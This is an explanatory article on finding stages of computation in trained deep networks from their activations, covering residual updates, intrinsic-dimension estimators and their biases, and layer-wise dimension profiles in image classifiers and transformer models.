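# Identifying stages of computation in trained deep networks from their activations

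## Stages, rounds and residual blocks

A deep neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of learned operations. Between operations, the network holds a vector of numbers called the activation, which anyone with access to the weights can record. These recordings often suggest that several consecutive operations work on the same sub-task, and that the kind of work then changes within a layer or two. Such a run of operations is called a stage of computation. Researchers try to determine where each stage begins and ends, and whether the stages, in order, follow the steps of a known algorithm, such as Newton's method for solving equations. If a match were confirmed, people could describe the computation with a procedure they can write down and check, instead of with millions of opaque weights.

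### The residual rule

In a feed-forward pass the computation runs once from input to output and never returns to an earlier layer. The unit that repeats along the way is the block, and in most deep networks of the past decade each block adds something to the activation instead of replacing it. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced this design in a family of convolutional image classifiers, the ResNets. They had found that ordinary convolutional networks can get worse with depth: a plain network of 34 layers had a higher training error than one of 18. With additive shortcuts the 34-layer network beat the 18-layer one by 2.8 percentage points, and the same recipe worked at 152 layers. The rule is

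h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l)),

where h(l) is the activation at layer l and f(h(l)) is the update, the vector that the block adds. Every block has its own weights, so f differs from block to block. A block with nothing to contribute only has to output zero.

The other main case is the transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many vision models. It splits its input into tokens (pieces of words, or patches of an image) and carries one vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each block as an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Both layers read from a running vector, the residual stream, and add their results back to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the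 outputs of all earlier layers. *Progressive Approximation in Deep Residual Networks* (2026) analyses ResNets and transformers under one such recurrence. The recurrence fits the original ResNets slightly less well, because they apply a nonlinearity after each addition and a learned projection wherever the size of the activation changes.

Because a single activation reveals little, studies usually work with a matrix of activations for each layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines this matrix by running N inputs through the network and stacking their activations at layer l, so that each row belongs to one input and each column to one of the D neurons at that layer. For a convolutional network, one first flattens each input's grid of activations into a single row. For a transformer, one also has to choose which tokens supply the rows. Curves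 of dimension or update size against depth come from the resulting series of N × D matrices.

### Eight numbers in three rounds

Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven steps, but a machine that adds pairs simultaneously needs three rounds. The first round leaves four partial sums, the second leaves two, and the third leaves the total. A round is one pass of an algorithm's repeated step, here "add neighbours in pairs". An iterate is the intermediate result after a given round, so the list of four sums is the first iterate and the list of two is the second. Rounds and iterates are parts of the algorithm, whether or not any network carries it out. A stage is a run of consecutive blocks in a network that do the same kind of work in the forward pass, and a stage boundary is the layer where one run gives way to the next.

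A residual network can carry out the pairwise sum with one slot of its activation for each number and one block for each round. For a pair (a, b), the block adds b to the first slot and −b to the second, which leaves (a+b, 0). The dimension of the representation and the relative update size are both easy to track. In a case this simple, the dimension is the rank of the activation matrix, which is the number of linearly independent columns. The relative update size is the length of the update divided by the length of the activation that receives it. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, the rank goes from 8 to 4, 2 and 1. The relative update size (using root-mean-square lengths) is exactly 1 in every round, because the number of pairs halves each time the variance of their members doubles. In this example, the rounds can be identified from the drops in dimension,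 while the constant relative update size shows only that each block makes a large change.

Trained networks rarely have exactly as many blocks as an algorithm has rounds. A nine-block network could use three blocks for each round of a three-round algorithm, and the curves would then depend on how those blocks divide the round's work.

| Arrangement | Rank after each block (8 at the start) | Relative update size of each block |
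|---|---|---|
| One block per round, old values erased | 4, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Three blocks per round, equal thirds of the work | 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.33, 0.38, 0.38, three times over |
| Three blocks per round, doing 80%, 15% and 5% | 8, 8, 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 0.80, 0.16, 0.05, three times over |
| One block per round, old values kept | 8, 8, 8 | 1, 0.71, 0.58 |

When the three blocks each make a third of the change, the updates are nearly equal in size and only the rank shows the boundaries. When the first block makes most of the change, each stage starts with a large update, and the two curves agree. Even then, rank drops only at the third block, when the last trace of the old value is gone, whereas a measure that weights each direction by its variance would already be near 4 after the first. The pairs might also be split across the blocks, two for the first block and one for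 each of the others, and the rank would fall to 6, then 5, then 4, with no plateau. Spreading one job over more blocks is consistent with what He and colleagues measured in ResNets of 20, 56 and 110 layers, where the layers of the deeper networks tended to change the signal less.

The last row of the table describes a network that writes the partial sums into spare slots and leaves the old numbers in place. It performs the same three rounds, but the rank stays at 8 because every partial sum is a linear combination of numbers that are still present. The relative update size falls because the activation keeps growing, although each round writes as much as the one before. So rounds can occur even when the dimension curve is flat, and a declining update curve does not mean that later rounds do less work.

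In a residual network, information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They also saw hints of deletion, including MLP neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so these neurons may subtract what they read. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports erasure in a four-layer transformer, where some attention heads remove what earlier heads wrote. A transformer layer therefore probably holds a mixture of the current iterate and leftovers from earlier ones, and the clean case in the first row of the table is the exception.

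### Two other things called stages

ResNets divide their blocks into groups. ResNet-50 has four groups of 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, which work on feature maps 56, 28, 14 and 7 pixels wide. Much of the literature calls these groups "stages", but "resolution group" is a safer name because engineers set the boundaries before training. The number of values in the activation halves at each boundary, from 802,816 in the first group to 100,352 in the last, regardless of what the network has learned. A fall in measured dimension at a boundary may therefore reflect only the architecture.

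A computational boundary can also fall inside a group of blocks that share a resolution. In *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017) trained a ResNet with ten blocks at a single resolution and found that the first few made large changes to the activation, up to twice its length, while the rest made small adjustments. The standard transformer has the same width in every block, so any boundary there has to come from training.

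"Stage" can also mean a period of training. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides the training of a small language model into five developmental stages. The model first learns which token tends to follow which, then common longer sequences, and later forms the attention heads that let it continue a repeated pattern. Computational stages instead follow one another through the layers of a trained network during a single forward pass.

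### Finding boundaries, then naming the algorithm

Matching a network to an algorithm involves two problems, and solving the first doesn't guarantee solving the second. The first is to find the boundaries between stages from the activations alone, without knowing what the network computes. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) did this for vision transformers in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*. They computed the cosine similarity between each token's activations at every pair of layers, which gave a layer-by-layer table with a few visible contiguous phases. A partitioning algorithm then placed the boundaries so that similarity was high within phases and low between them. Jacobs and colleagues warn that similar activations do not prove similar function, since two layers may produce nearly the same vector through different computations, and they also tested the phases by other means.

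A well-known proposal divides a language model's computation into four stages. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Interfering with the first layer was catastrophic, while the middle layers tolerated both operations well. From these results and measurements of attention and individual neurons, they proposed that a model first joins tokens into words and names, then builds features, then turns features into candidate predictions, and finally sharpens the prediction by removing what is no longer useful. They describe the boundaries as fuzzy and allow that two stages may run at once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) credits them with the term "stages of inference" and uses a later division into three.

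These stages are described by their function, such as "builds features", which is too imprecise to make them rounds of an algorithm. An algorithm specifies the exact numerical value each intermediate result should have. The second problem is to determine which rounds of which algorithm the stages correspond to, once the stages are known.

In the eight-number network, the curves alone cannot identify the algorithm. Ranks of 8, 4, 2 and 1 fit pairwise addition, but they fit equally well a network that takes the larger of each pair, one that adds the first number to the fifth instead of the second, or one that discards half of its input at every step. Choosing between them requires looking at what the activations contain. One can check whether a simple read-out recovers the four predicted sums after the first stage, or replace one partial sum with its value from another run and see whether the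 total shifts by the difference. Most published matches rest on such evidence about content (read-outs, predicted trajectories, interventions), while dimension and update size mostly help find the boundaries between stages.

### Origins: refinement and unrolling

The idea that consecutive blocks might share one job came from attempts to explain why deleting a block from a ResNet raises its error only slightly. The usual view at the time was that every layer computed new, more abstract features from the layer below, so removing one should have disrupted every layer above it. This did happen in the older VGG design, where deleting any layer of a 15-layer network raised the error on a ten-class task to about 90%, which is chance. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that the blocks in a resolution group all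 estimate the same features. The first block gives a rough estimate, the others refine it, and the level of representation changes only between groups. A missing block then leaves the next one with a noisier version of the input it expects. Others explained the same robustness by treating a ResNet as an ensemble of many shallow networks, and the deletion results alone fit either account.

Greff and colleagues expressed their proposal as an equation. If a(k) is a feature's value after block k of a group, and A is the value it converges towards, the error a(k) − A should average zero over all inputs, which implies that the average update is also zero. They tested this on ResNet-50 with 5,000 validation images. The mean error was close to zero in the first three groups but not in the fourth, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block within each group.

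This is weaker support than it looks. Batch normalisation, a standard component of these networks, already pushes the average update towards zero, as the paper acknowledges. The eight-number network would also pass this test, although each of its blocks produces a new set of quantities and refines nothing. If its final activation is taken as the target, the mean error is zero in every slot, and the average spread falls from 1.21 to 0.84, 0.50 and 0 (in units of the inputs' standard deviation).

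Pictures of what single filters respond to are more direct evidence on the claim. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017), in *Visualizing Residual Networks*, followed one channel through the three blocks of the last group of a ResNet. They looked at the nine images that activated the channel most after each block. One showed a tandem bicycle after the first block, six did after the second, and all nine did after the third. This looks like refinement of a single feature. The pattern is not universal, because another filter, in an early group, responded to nothing recognisable at first and to parallel lines two blocks later. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, apply the idea of refinement to language models. They describe early layers whose top-ranked predictions are mostly common words, which later layers replace with words that suit the context.

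Older engineering work goes the other way and builds networks from algorithms. *Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) traces this approach to Gregor and LeCun's work on sparse coding, the problem of describing a signal with as few dictionary entries as possible. A standard solver repeatedly multiplies its current estimate by a matrix, adds a term that depends on the signal, and sets small values to zero. Each repetition closely resembles a network layer, so Gregor and LeCun wrote out a fixed number of repetitions as layers and trained the matrices on data. The trained network reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of the solver.

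The designer of an unrolled network chooses how layers correspond to rounds, so nobody has to discover it. Training can still weaken this correspondence. Later versions let the matrices differ from layer to layer, so the third layer's output may no longer equal the solver's third iterate.

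## Estimating the dimension of a layer's activations

Rank worked for the eight-number network because its blocks erased old values exactly. A trained network erases almost nothing exactly, so the rank of an activation matrix is usually as large as its shape allows, whatever the layer does. A useful estimator must give weak directions less weight. Linear estimators weight each direction by its variance, while nearest-neighbour estimators use the distances between points and allow for curved surfaces. The two approaches can give very different numbers for the same layer without either being wrong.

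### Linear directions, weighted by variance

A linear estimator takes the N × D activation matrix, subtracts the mean of each column, and computes the covariance matrix. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of that matrix are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio combines them into one number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If m eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is m. For eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it is 64/20 = 3.2, which is less than 5 because the first direction holds half of the variance. The stable rank is a cruder measure that divides the sum of the eigenvalues by the largest, giving 8/4 = 2 in this example.

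Dimension can also be estimated from the entropy of the eigenvalues. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ measures how evenly the variance is spread. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use H itself, which they call von Neumann entropy. The original "effective rank", which they trace to Roy and Vetterli, is the exponential of the entropy computed in the same way from the singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Some papers also call exp(H) the effective rank.

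The choice of formula matters most when a layer has high variance in a few directions and low variance in many others. The last column below describes a layer of width 4,096 in which two directions have variance 1 and the rest have variance 0.001.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | Two strong directions, 4,094 weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2 | 6.1 |
| Participation ratio | 3.2 | 18.5 |
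| Exponential of eigenvalue entropy | 4 | about 630 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 4.76 | about 3,940 |
| Rank | 5 | 4,096 |

The measures come in this order for every spectrum, apart from ties. A reported effective rank therefore means little without its formula.

### Dimension from neighbour distances

Nearest-neighbour estimators use the fact that the volume of a ball in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of its radius. The simplest is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2017). For each point, it uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ and r₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

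Suppose that points are spread evenly around the chosen point, at least as far out as the second neighbour. The first neighbour is then equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is the smaller ball's share of the volume, so

P(μ > m) = m^(−d).

In two dimensions, a quarter of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, while in ten dimensions only one in 1,024 does. The formula doesn't depend on the density of the points, so the density may vary from region to region as long as it is roughly constant within each small ball.

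Taking logarithms gives −log P(μ > m) = d log m, a straight line through the origin with slope d. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, fit that line and report its slope. They leave out the largest tenth of the ratios because a few isolated points can change the slope. On a heavy-tailed sample of dimension 20, the slope was 6.05 with all the ratios and 22.16 without the top tenth. On a rolled-up sheet, it was 2.01 in both cases.

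TwoNN measures dimension at the smallest distances in the sample, where noise is most visible. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, give the example of 5,000 points on a spiral in three-dimensional space, with a little noise added. A single parameter generates the whole spiral, but TwoNN returns 2.99. Their own estimator, Gride, uses the ratio of the distances to two more remote neighbours, the n₁-th and the n₂-th. Under the same assumption of even density, the ratio μ has the distribution

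f(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(n₂−n₁−1) / [B(n₂−n₁, n₁) · μ^((n₂−1)d+1)],

where B is the beta function, a normalising constant. Software then searches for the value of d that makes the observed ratios most probable. With n₁ = 1 and n₂ = 2 the formula reduces to TwoNN. Analysts usually set n₂ = 2n₁ and increase n₁ step by step, which gives a curve of dimension against scale. A plateau in that curve suggests a dimension that doesn't depend on the noise.

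TwoNN can also estimate dimension at larger scales, but only by discarding points so that the remaining ones lie further apart. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2022) compared TwoNN with Gride on a noisy two-dimensional sheet and found that Gride reached the correct dimension sooner and varied less. Choosing the plateau still requires judgement. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) selects a scale separately for each model and checkpoint, so the scale can differ between models.

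The third common estimator is older and uses all of the k nearest neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, derived it from the same picture of evenly scattered points. If Tⱼ is the distance from a point x to its j-th neighbour, the estimate at x is

d(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]^(−1), summing over j = 1, …, k−1.

Levina and Bickel average this estimate over all points and over k from 10 to 20. A common variant averages the logarithms over all points before inverting. With k = 2, this variant is TwoNN estimated by maximum likelihood instead of by fitting a line.

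### A coil in three dimensions

A wire can be wound into ten turns of radius 1 and stretched until its points vary as much along the coil's axis as in each direction across it. For 2,500 points from this wire, the participation ratio is about 2.99 because the variance is almost equal in three directions. TwoNN gives about 1 because each point's nearest neighbours lie just before and after it on the wire. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) includes a similar helix among its test sets. On it, TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator both returned 1.0, and a method based on principal components returned 3.0.

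Both numbers are correct, because one parameter fixes a position on the wire but a linear read-out needs three coordinates to describe it. A block that straightened the coil would reduce the participation ratio from 3 to 1 and leave TwoNN at 1, so a real change in the representation can appear in one depth profile but not the other.

The coil also shows how much the estimate depends on scale. With only 100 points, the average gap between points along the wire is wider than the gap between turns, so many points have their nearest neighbour on an adjacent turn. The estimate then rises towards 2, the dimension of the cylinder the wire winds around.

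### What distorts the estimates

High dimension is the most serious problem for nearest-neighbour methods, which underestimate it. Huang and colleagues obtained TwoNN estimates of 9.1, 18.8 and 40.2 from 2,500 points in cubes of dimension 10, 24 and 70. For the 70-dimensional cube, the maximum-likelihood estimator gave 35.7, while the principal-component method gave 71.0 because a cube is flat and suits a linear method. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that both nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate by more as the true dimension grows.

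Estimators that assume a small, evenly filled neighbourhood around each point fail in high-dimensional spaces, because even the nearest neighbour is far away. In 50 dimensions, a ball with one five-thousandth of the volume of a larger ball has 84% of its radius. The ratio of the distances to the second and first nearest neighbours, r₂/r₁, also becomes less informative. Its mean is d/(d−1), which is 1.010 for dimension 100 and 1.005 for dimension 200. The estimates therefore tend to be too low, and users often treat them as lower bounds. This bias also flattens the peaks of a depth profile, so that a true fall from 70 to 24, for example, appears as a fall from 40 to 19.

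TwoNN's error falls slowly as the sample grows. Across 24 synthetic datasets, Huang and colleagues measured an average error of 15.5% with 625 points and 10.8% with 5,000. Linear measures also depend on sample size. If D directions have equal variance, N samples give a participation ratio of roughly ND/(N + D), so 500 samples from a layer with 4,096 such directions would give about 446. Curves from different sample sizes are therefore not comparable, even for the same network.

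Noise, by contrast, usually raises the estimate. It spreads points in every direction, and a nearest-neighbour method counts those directions once the distance between neighbours is as small as the noise. More data can therefore increase the error, because it brings neighbours closer together. Facco and colleagues sampled a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions and found that the estimate levelled off at 2 with about 1,000 points but was higher with more. Using larger neighbourhoods reduces the problem but requires assuming that the density is even over a wider region. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (Di Noia, Macocco and colleagues, 2026) addresses this trade-off by choosing the neighbourhood size separately for each point.

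The estimate also fails when two rows are identical, because r₁ is then zero and the ratio is infinite or undefined. This happens easily at the input of a language model, where every occurrence of a token starts from the same vector unless the model adds position information. Removing exact duplicates solves this, but near-duplicates still produce very large ratios and pull the estimate down. In a linear measure, a duplicate only doubles one point's weight.

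### Four image classifiers, several estimators

Huang and colleagues tried to correct these biases by calibration and then applied the result to trained networks. They started with DANCo, which uses the distances to neighbours and the angles between the directions in which neighbours lie. DANCo simulates points in balls of dimension 1, 2, 3 and so on, and picks the dimension whose simulated distances and angles best match the data. Huang and colleagues separated the distance and angle parts and replaced the distance part with Gride. On synthetic data with noise equal to 40% of the typical neighbour spacing, this replacement cut the average error from 27.7% to 17.6%, but the original DANCo was more accurate on clean data.

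They also tried two ways of comparing angles, because activation vectors often differ in length. The "full" version matches both the average angle and the spread of angles, and the "profiled" version matches only the spread. In a test on 70-dimensional Gaussian points, they multiplied each point by its own random factor. With the original distance measure, the full version then estimated the dimension at 22.8 and the profiled version at 66.7. When they divided the factors out again, the full version estimated 71.9, which shows that the unequal lengths caused the error.

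For the trained networks, they used AlexNet and VGG-16, two older convolutional classifiers without residual connections, and the residual networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. They recorded activations for 500 images at a time, from seven ImageNet categories, and removed duplicate rows. With TwoNN, the maximum-likelihood estimator and profiled Gride, the estimated dimension rose through the early layers and fell towards the output. The profiled Gride estimate peaked at the second pooling layer in AlexNet and VGG-16, about 23% of the way through the network, and at the end of the second resolution group in the ResNets, at 43% to 47%.

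The values are another matter. At AlexNet's second pooling layer, profiled Gride gave a median of 115, while TwoNN gave about 65 on one of the subsamples. TwoNN was slightly higher still at the first pooling layer, at 69, so the two methods don't quite agree on where the peak lies. The full version differs far more:

| Network | Profiled, at its peak | Full, same layer | Profiled, output | Full, output |
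|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 115 | 17 | 22 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 197 | 18 | 20 | 18 |
| ResNet-18 | 248 | 37 | 33 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | 245 | 37 | 31 | 24 |

Between these two layers of AlexNet, the profiled estimate falls by a factor of five, while the full estimate rises from 17 to 22. In VGG-16, the full estimate is the same at both layers. So the three estimators that the study plotted together agree on shape, but not every reasonable calibration of the same activations gives that shape.

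The true dimension is unknown, so neither version's estimates can be checked against it. The average angles in all four networks lie below the range that the simulated balls produce. The profiled version was designed for this situation, which is the study's reason for preferring it. But the low angles also mean that the activations don't resemble the reference data behind either version. A difference between estimates of 20 and 200 at one layer may be due more to the calibration than to the network.

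### A rise that true dimension does not allow

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. Almost every layer of a standard network is a Lipschitz map, meaning it can increase the distance between two points by at most some fixed factor. (Ordinary self-attention satisfies this only for bounded inputs.) They prove that such a map cannot raise the dimension of the data, defined by how the probability inside a ball grows with its radius as the radius shrinks to zero, so the true dimension cannot rise with depth. Yet the estimated dimension rises in the early layers of convolutional networks, vision transformers and language models, even when it is estimated for one image category at a time.

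A constant bias can't explain this, because it wouldn't alter the direction of the change. The conflict is sharper for language models, because finite prompts over a finite vocabulary produce a countable set of activations, whose strict dimension is zero at every layer.

They recorded neighbour distances in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B to find out what the estimators respond to. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2 move out to 2.0 and 2.2, their ratio falls from 1.2 to 1.1 and the implied dimension nearly doubles. Layer width can't explain this, since it is 4,096 throughout. The vectors get longer with depth, but this is only part of the explanation, because multiplying every vector by the same factor leaves the ratios unchanged.

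The entropy of the eigenvalues followed a curve similar to that of the Gride estimates, including in the image models. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that rising profiles reflect variance spreading over more linear directions. This is plausible, but it is based on the similarity of two curves, and the coil shows that the two kinds of measure can give different results.

A rising profile can also be consistent with the theorem. Facco and colleagues' noisy sheet has a strict dimension of 22, but an estimate at the right scale gives 2. A layer that magnified the 20 weak directions would push the estimate towards 22 without creating any new dimension. The rise can thus reflect a real change in which directions matter at the scale of the sample. It is evidence that the geometry has changed at that layer, but not a count of the variables that the network represents.

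### Choosing the rows

Some of the largest differences between published curves may come from choices made before any estimator runs, above all which of a transformer's tokens supply the rows. For language models, Schulte and Rügamer took the last token of each of 10,000 prompts, because its vector can contain information from the whole prompt. For vision transformers, they took the class token, an extra token whose vector is used to make the model's prediction. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, took the last-position vector at every step while a model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems. Many of their rows therefore come from the same text, and a point's nearest neighbour may be the vector from an adjacent step.

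Averaging the token vectors of each prompt into one row also changes the result. Suppose token vectors vary equally in 100 directions. All tokens in a prompt have the same values along 5 of these directions, and their values along the other 95 are independent from token to token. The participation ratio over single tokens is 100. Averaging 100 tokens per prompt divides the variance along the 95 directions by 100, which lowers the ratio to 7.1.

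Centring (subtracting the mean) doesn't affect nearest-neighbour estimators, because it leaves all distances unchanged, but it can determine the result of linear measures. Schulte and Rügamer found an average cosine similarity of around 0.8 between the last-token vectors of different prompts in Pythia. If one scales those vectors to length 1 without centring them, the direction of their mean accounts for at least 80% of the total squared length, and the participation ratio can't exceed 1/0.8², or about 1.6, however the activations vary in other directions.

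Centring offers no protection against a single very long vector. Take 99 mutually orthogonal token vectors of length 1, and add one of length 100 that is orthogonal to them all. Without centring, the eigenvalues are proportional to the squared lengths, so there are 99 ones and a single 10,000. The participation ratio is

(10,000 + 99)² / (10,000² + 99) ≈ 1.02.

Without the long vector, the participation ratio is 99. Centring doesn't solve the problem, since the participation ratio is then 1.02 with the long vector and 98 without it. With the long vector included, the stable rank is 1.01. The effective rank computed from singular values depends less on extreme lengths, but it is still only about 20. TwoNN would hardly change in a large sample, because one token contributes one ratio among thousands.

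Language models produce a few such vectors, known as massive activations, often at the first token. If one appears at an early layer and disappears near the output, the participation ratio will fall sharply and then recover, even if every other token keeps the same geometry throughout. Computing the curve with and without the longest vectors shows whether this has happened. Scaling every row to length 1 removes the effect, and in this example gives an uncentred ratio of 100, but it discards any information in the lengths.

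## How dimension changes from layer to layer

In trained image classifiers, estimated dimension usually rises over the early layers and then falls towards the output. The pattern varies more in transformers. One study can find a peak at the same depth where another study of the same language model finds a valley, because they estimate the dimension of different sets of activation vectors.

### Rise and fall in image classifiers

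Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, measured how intrinsic dimension rises and falls across the layers of 14 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, eight VGGs and five ResNets). They took 500 images from each of seven categories, ran TwoNN on each category separately and averaged the results. They plotted the averages against relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. The VGG and ResNet curves rose together to peaks of 100 to 120, between 20% and 40% of the way through the network, then fell to low values at the output, often around ten. AlexNet's rise was weaker. Since TwoNN underestimates high dimensions, the true fall may be steeper.

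Doimo repeated the measurement on ResNet-152 with the Gride estimator and 90,000 images from 300 categories. The dimension peaked at layer 34 of 153 and was about 20 at the output.

Ansuini and colleagues traced the early rise to irrelevant variation in the input. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a small convolutional network had shown no rise. To each image they added a random amount of brightness, the same for every pixel, which stretched the data along one direction and lowered the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to 3. A network trained on the altered digits still classified about 98% of them correctly, but the dimension now rose in its early layers before falling.

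*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the extreme case of the same effect, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large enough factor lowers the estimated dimension to one, however many other coordinates vary. If a layer then shrinks the stretched coordinate, the estimate rises because variation in the others becomes detectable again. The first part of an image classifier may therefore be a clean-up stage that removes this kind of dominant variation. In a network trained on photographs, that could be variation in brightness, but it could also be something else.

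The later fall depends on what the network learns. Ansuini and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels, so the network could fit the training set only by memorising it. Dimension then grew through the second half of the network and almost reached the width of the output layer.

They also found that networks with a lower dimension in the last hidden layer tend to be more accurate. On about 2,000 images from all categories, the estimated dimension ranged from 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet, and its correlation with the error rate across the 14 networks was 0.94. Doimo checked whether the same holds for individual categories within ResNet-152. Their dimensions at the output ranged from 13 to 29 and had almost no relation to how accurately the network classified them. The correlation therefore helps to compare whole networks, but it doesn't show that compressing a category makes it easier to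 recognise.

### The tunnel

A fall in dimension does not show whether the later layers still contribute to the task. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Tunnel Effect* with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the frozen activations of one layer. In image classifiers, probes on the early layers came close to the full network's accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy and compressed the representation.

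They measured dimension by numerical rank, the number of eigenvalues of the covariance matrix above one-thousandth of the largest. In a VGG-19 and a plain multilayer perceptron trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, this rank fell to about ten in the tunnel. In the VGG-19, images of the same category moved closer together while the centres of the categories moved apart.

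The tunnel starts at the first layer whose probe reaches a chosen fraction of the final accuracy. The table gives that layer for two such fractions. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories, and CINIC-10 is a larger dataset with ten categories.

| Network | Training data | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 5 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 8 |
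| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 29 |
| ResNet-34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 | 30 |
| ResNet-34 | CINIC-10 | 17 | 17 |

The boundary is sharp in VGG-19, and the choice does not affect where it falls. In ResNet-34, the choice moves the boundary by nine layers on CIFAR-10, by one on CIFAR-100 and not at all on CINIC-10, so "the start of the tunnel" is partly a convention on CIFAR-10. The rank curve of the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 also has a spike at layer 29, the end of the second-to-last resolution group. The spike is probably due as much to the architecture as to the task.

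Adding layers to the perceptron lengthened the tunnel, but the tunnel still started at layer 4. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 and VGG-19 both reached the 95% level at layer 7. In these networks, the feature-building stage takes a fixed number of layers regardless of total depth. The curves of Ansuini and colleagues, by contrast, line up when plotted against relative depth. The two studies used different data and measures, so a new network won't necessarily follow either pattern.

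Masarczyk and colleagues also trained probes to classify ten CIFAR-100 categories from the activations of networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most experiments, the best layer for these new categories was the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy then fell along with the rank. So the tunnel discards information that is unnecessary for the original task. But resetting the tunnel's weights to their initial values made the network much less accurate, even though training had changed those weights little.

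### Two peaks in image transformers

Unlike a classifier, a model that has to reconstruct its input can't discard everything except the category. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of such models in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*. Image GPT predicts an image pixel by pixel, and ESM-2 fills in missing amino acids in protein sequences. For each image or protein, the researchers averaged its token vectors into one row, then applied TwoNN to the rows.

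In the small, medium and large Image GPT models, dimension rose to peaks of 25, 28 and 32 respectively, then fell to about 22 at 40% of the depth. In the medium and large models, it rose again to a second, shallower peak near the end. In Doimo's checkpoints of the large model, the first peak was complete after 260,000 training iterations, and the second grew over the remaining 740,000.

In ESM-2, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32 in the first third of the network, fell to a long plateau at 5 to 7, and finally climbed back to roughly the input's dimension. On the plateau, more than 90% of each protein's nearest neighbours stayed the same from one block to the next in the larger models. In the first 40% of the layers, only about half did.

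Valeriani and colleagues then measured how often nearest neighbours share a meaningful label at different layers. In Image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same ImageNet category was highest at about 40% depth, near the minimum of dimension, and reached 0.35 in the large model. For proteins with a shared ancestor but very different sequences, the share was about 0.8 on the plateau and 0.4 in the last hidden layer. They concluded that these models behave like autoencoders, first encoding the data into a compact, abstract form and then decoding it.

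This account is reasonable for the two families, but the number of peaks varies among transformers. In preliminary tests on language models, GPT-2-XL had no comparable second peak, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 had three peaks with two minima.

### A high-dimensional phase in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied language models more systematically in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They used five models with 32 layers and a width of 4,096: OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B. They drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and represented each sequence by its last token's vector. They estimated dimension with Gride, choosing a neighbourhood size at which the estimate was stable.

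All five models had a phase of high dimension. In four of them, it began around layer 6 or 7, about 20% of the way through the network, and was mostly over by layer 20, about 60% of the way through. In OPT, it lasted from layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the last layer was usually lower than the first, but in OLMo the two were equally high.

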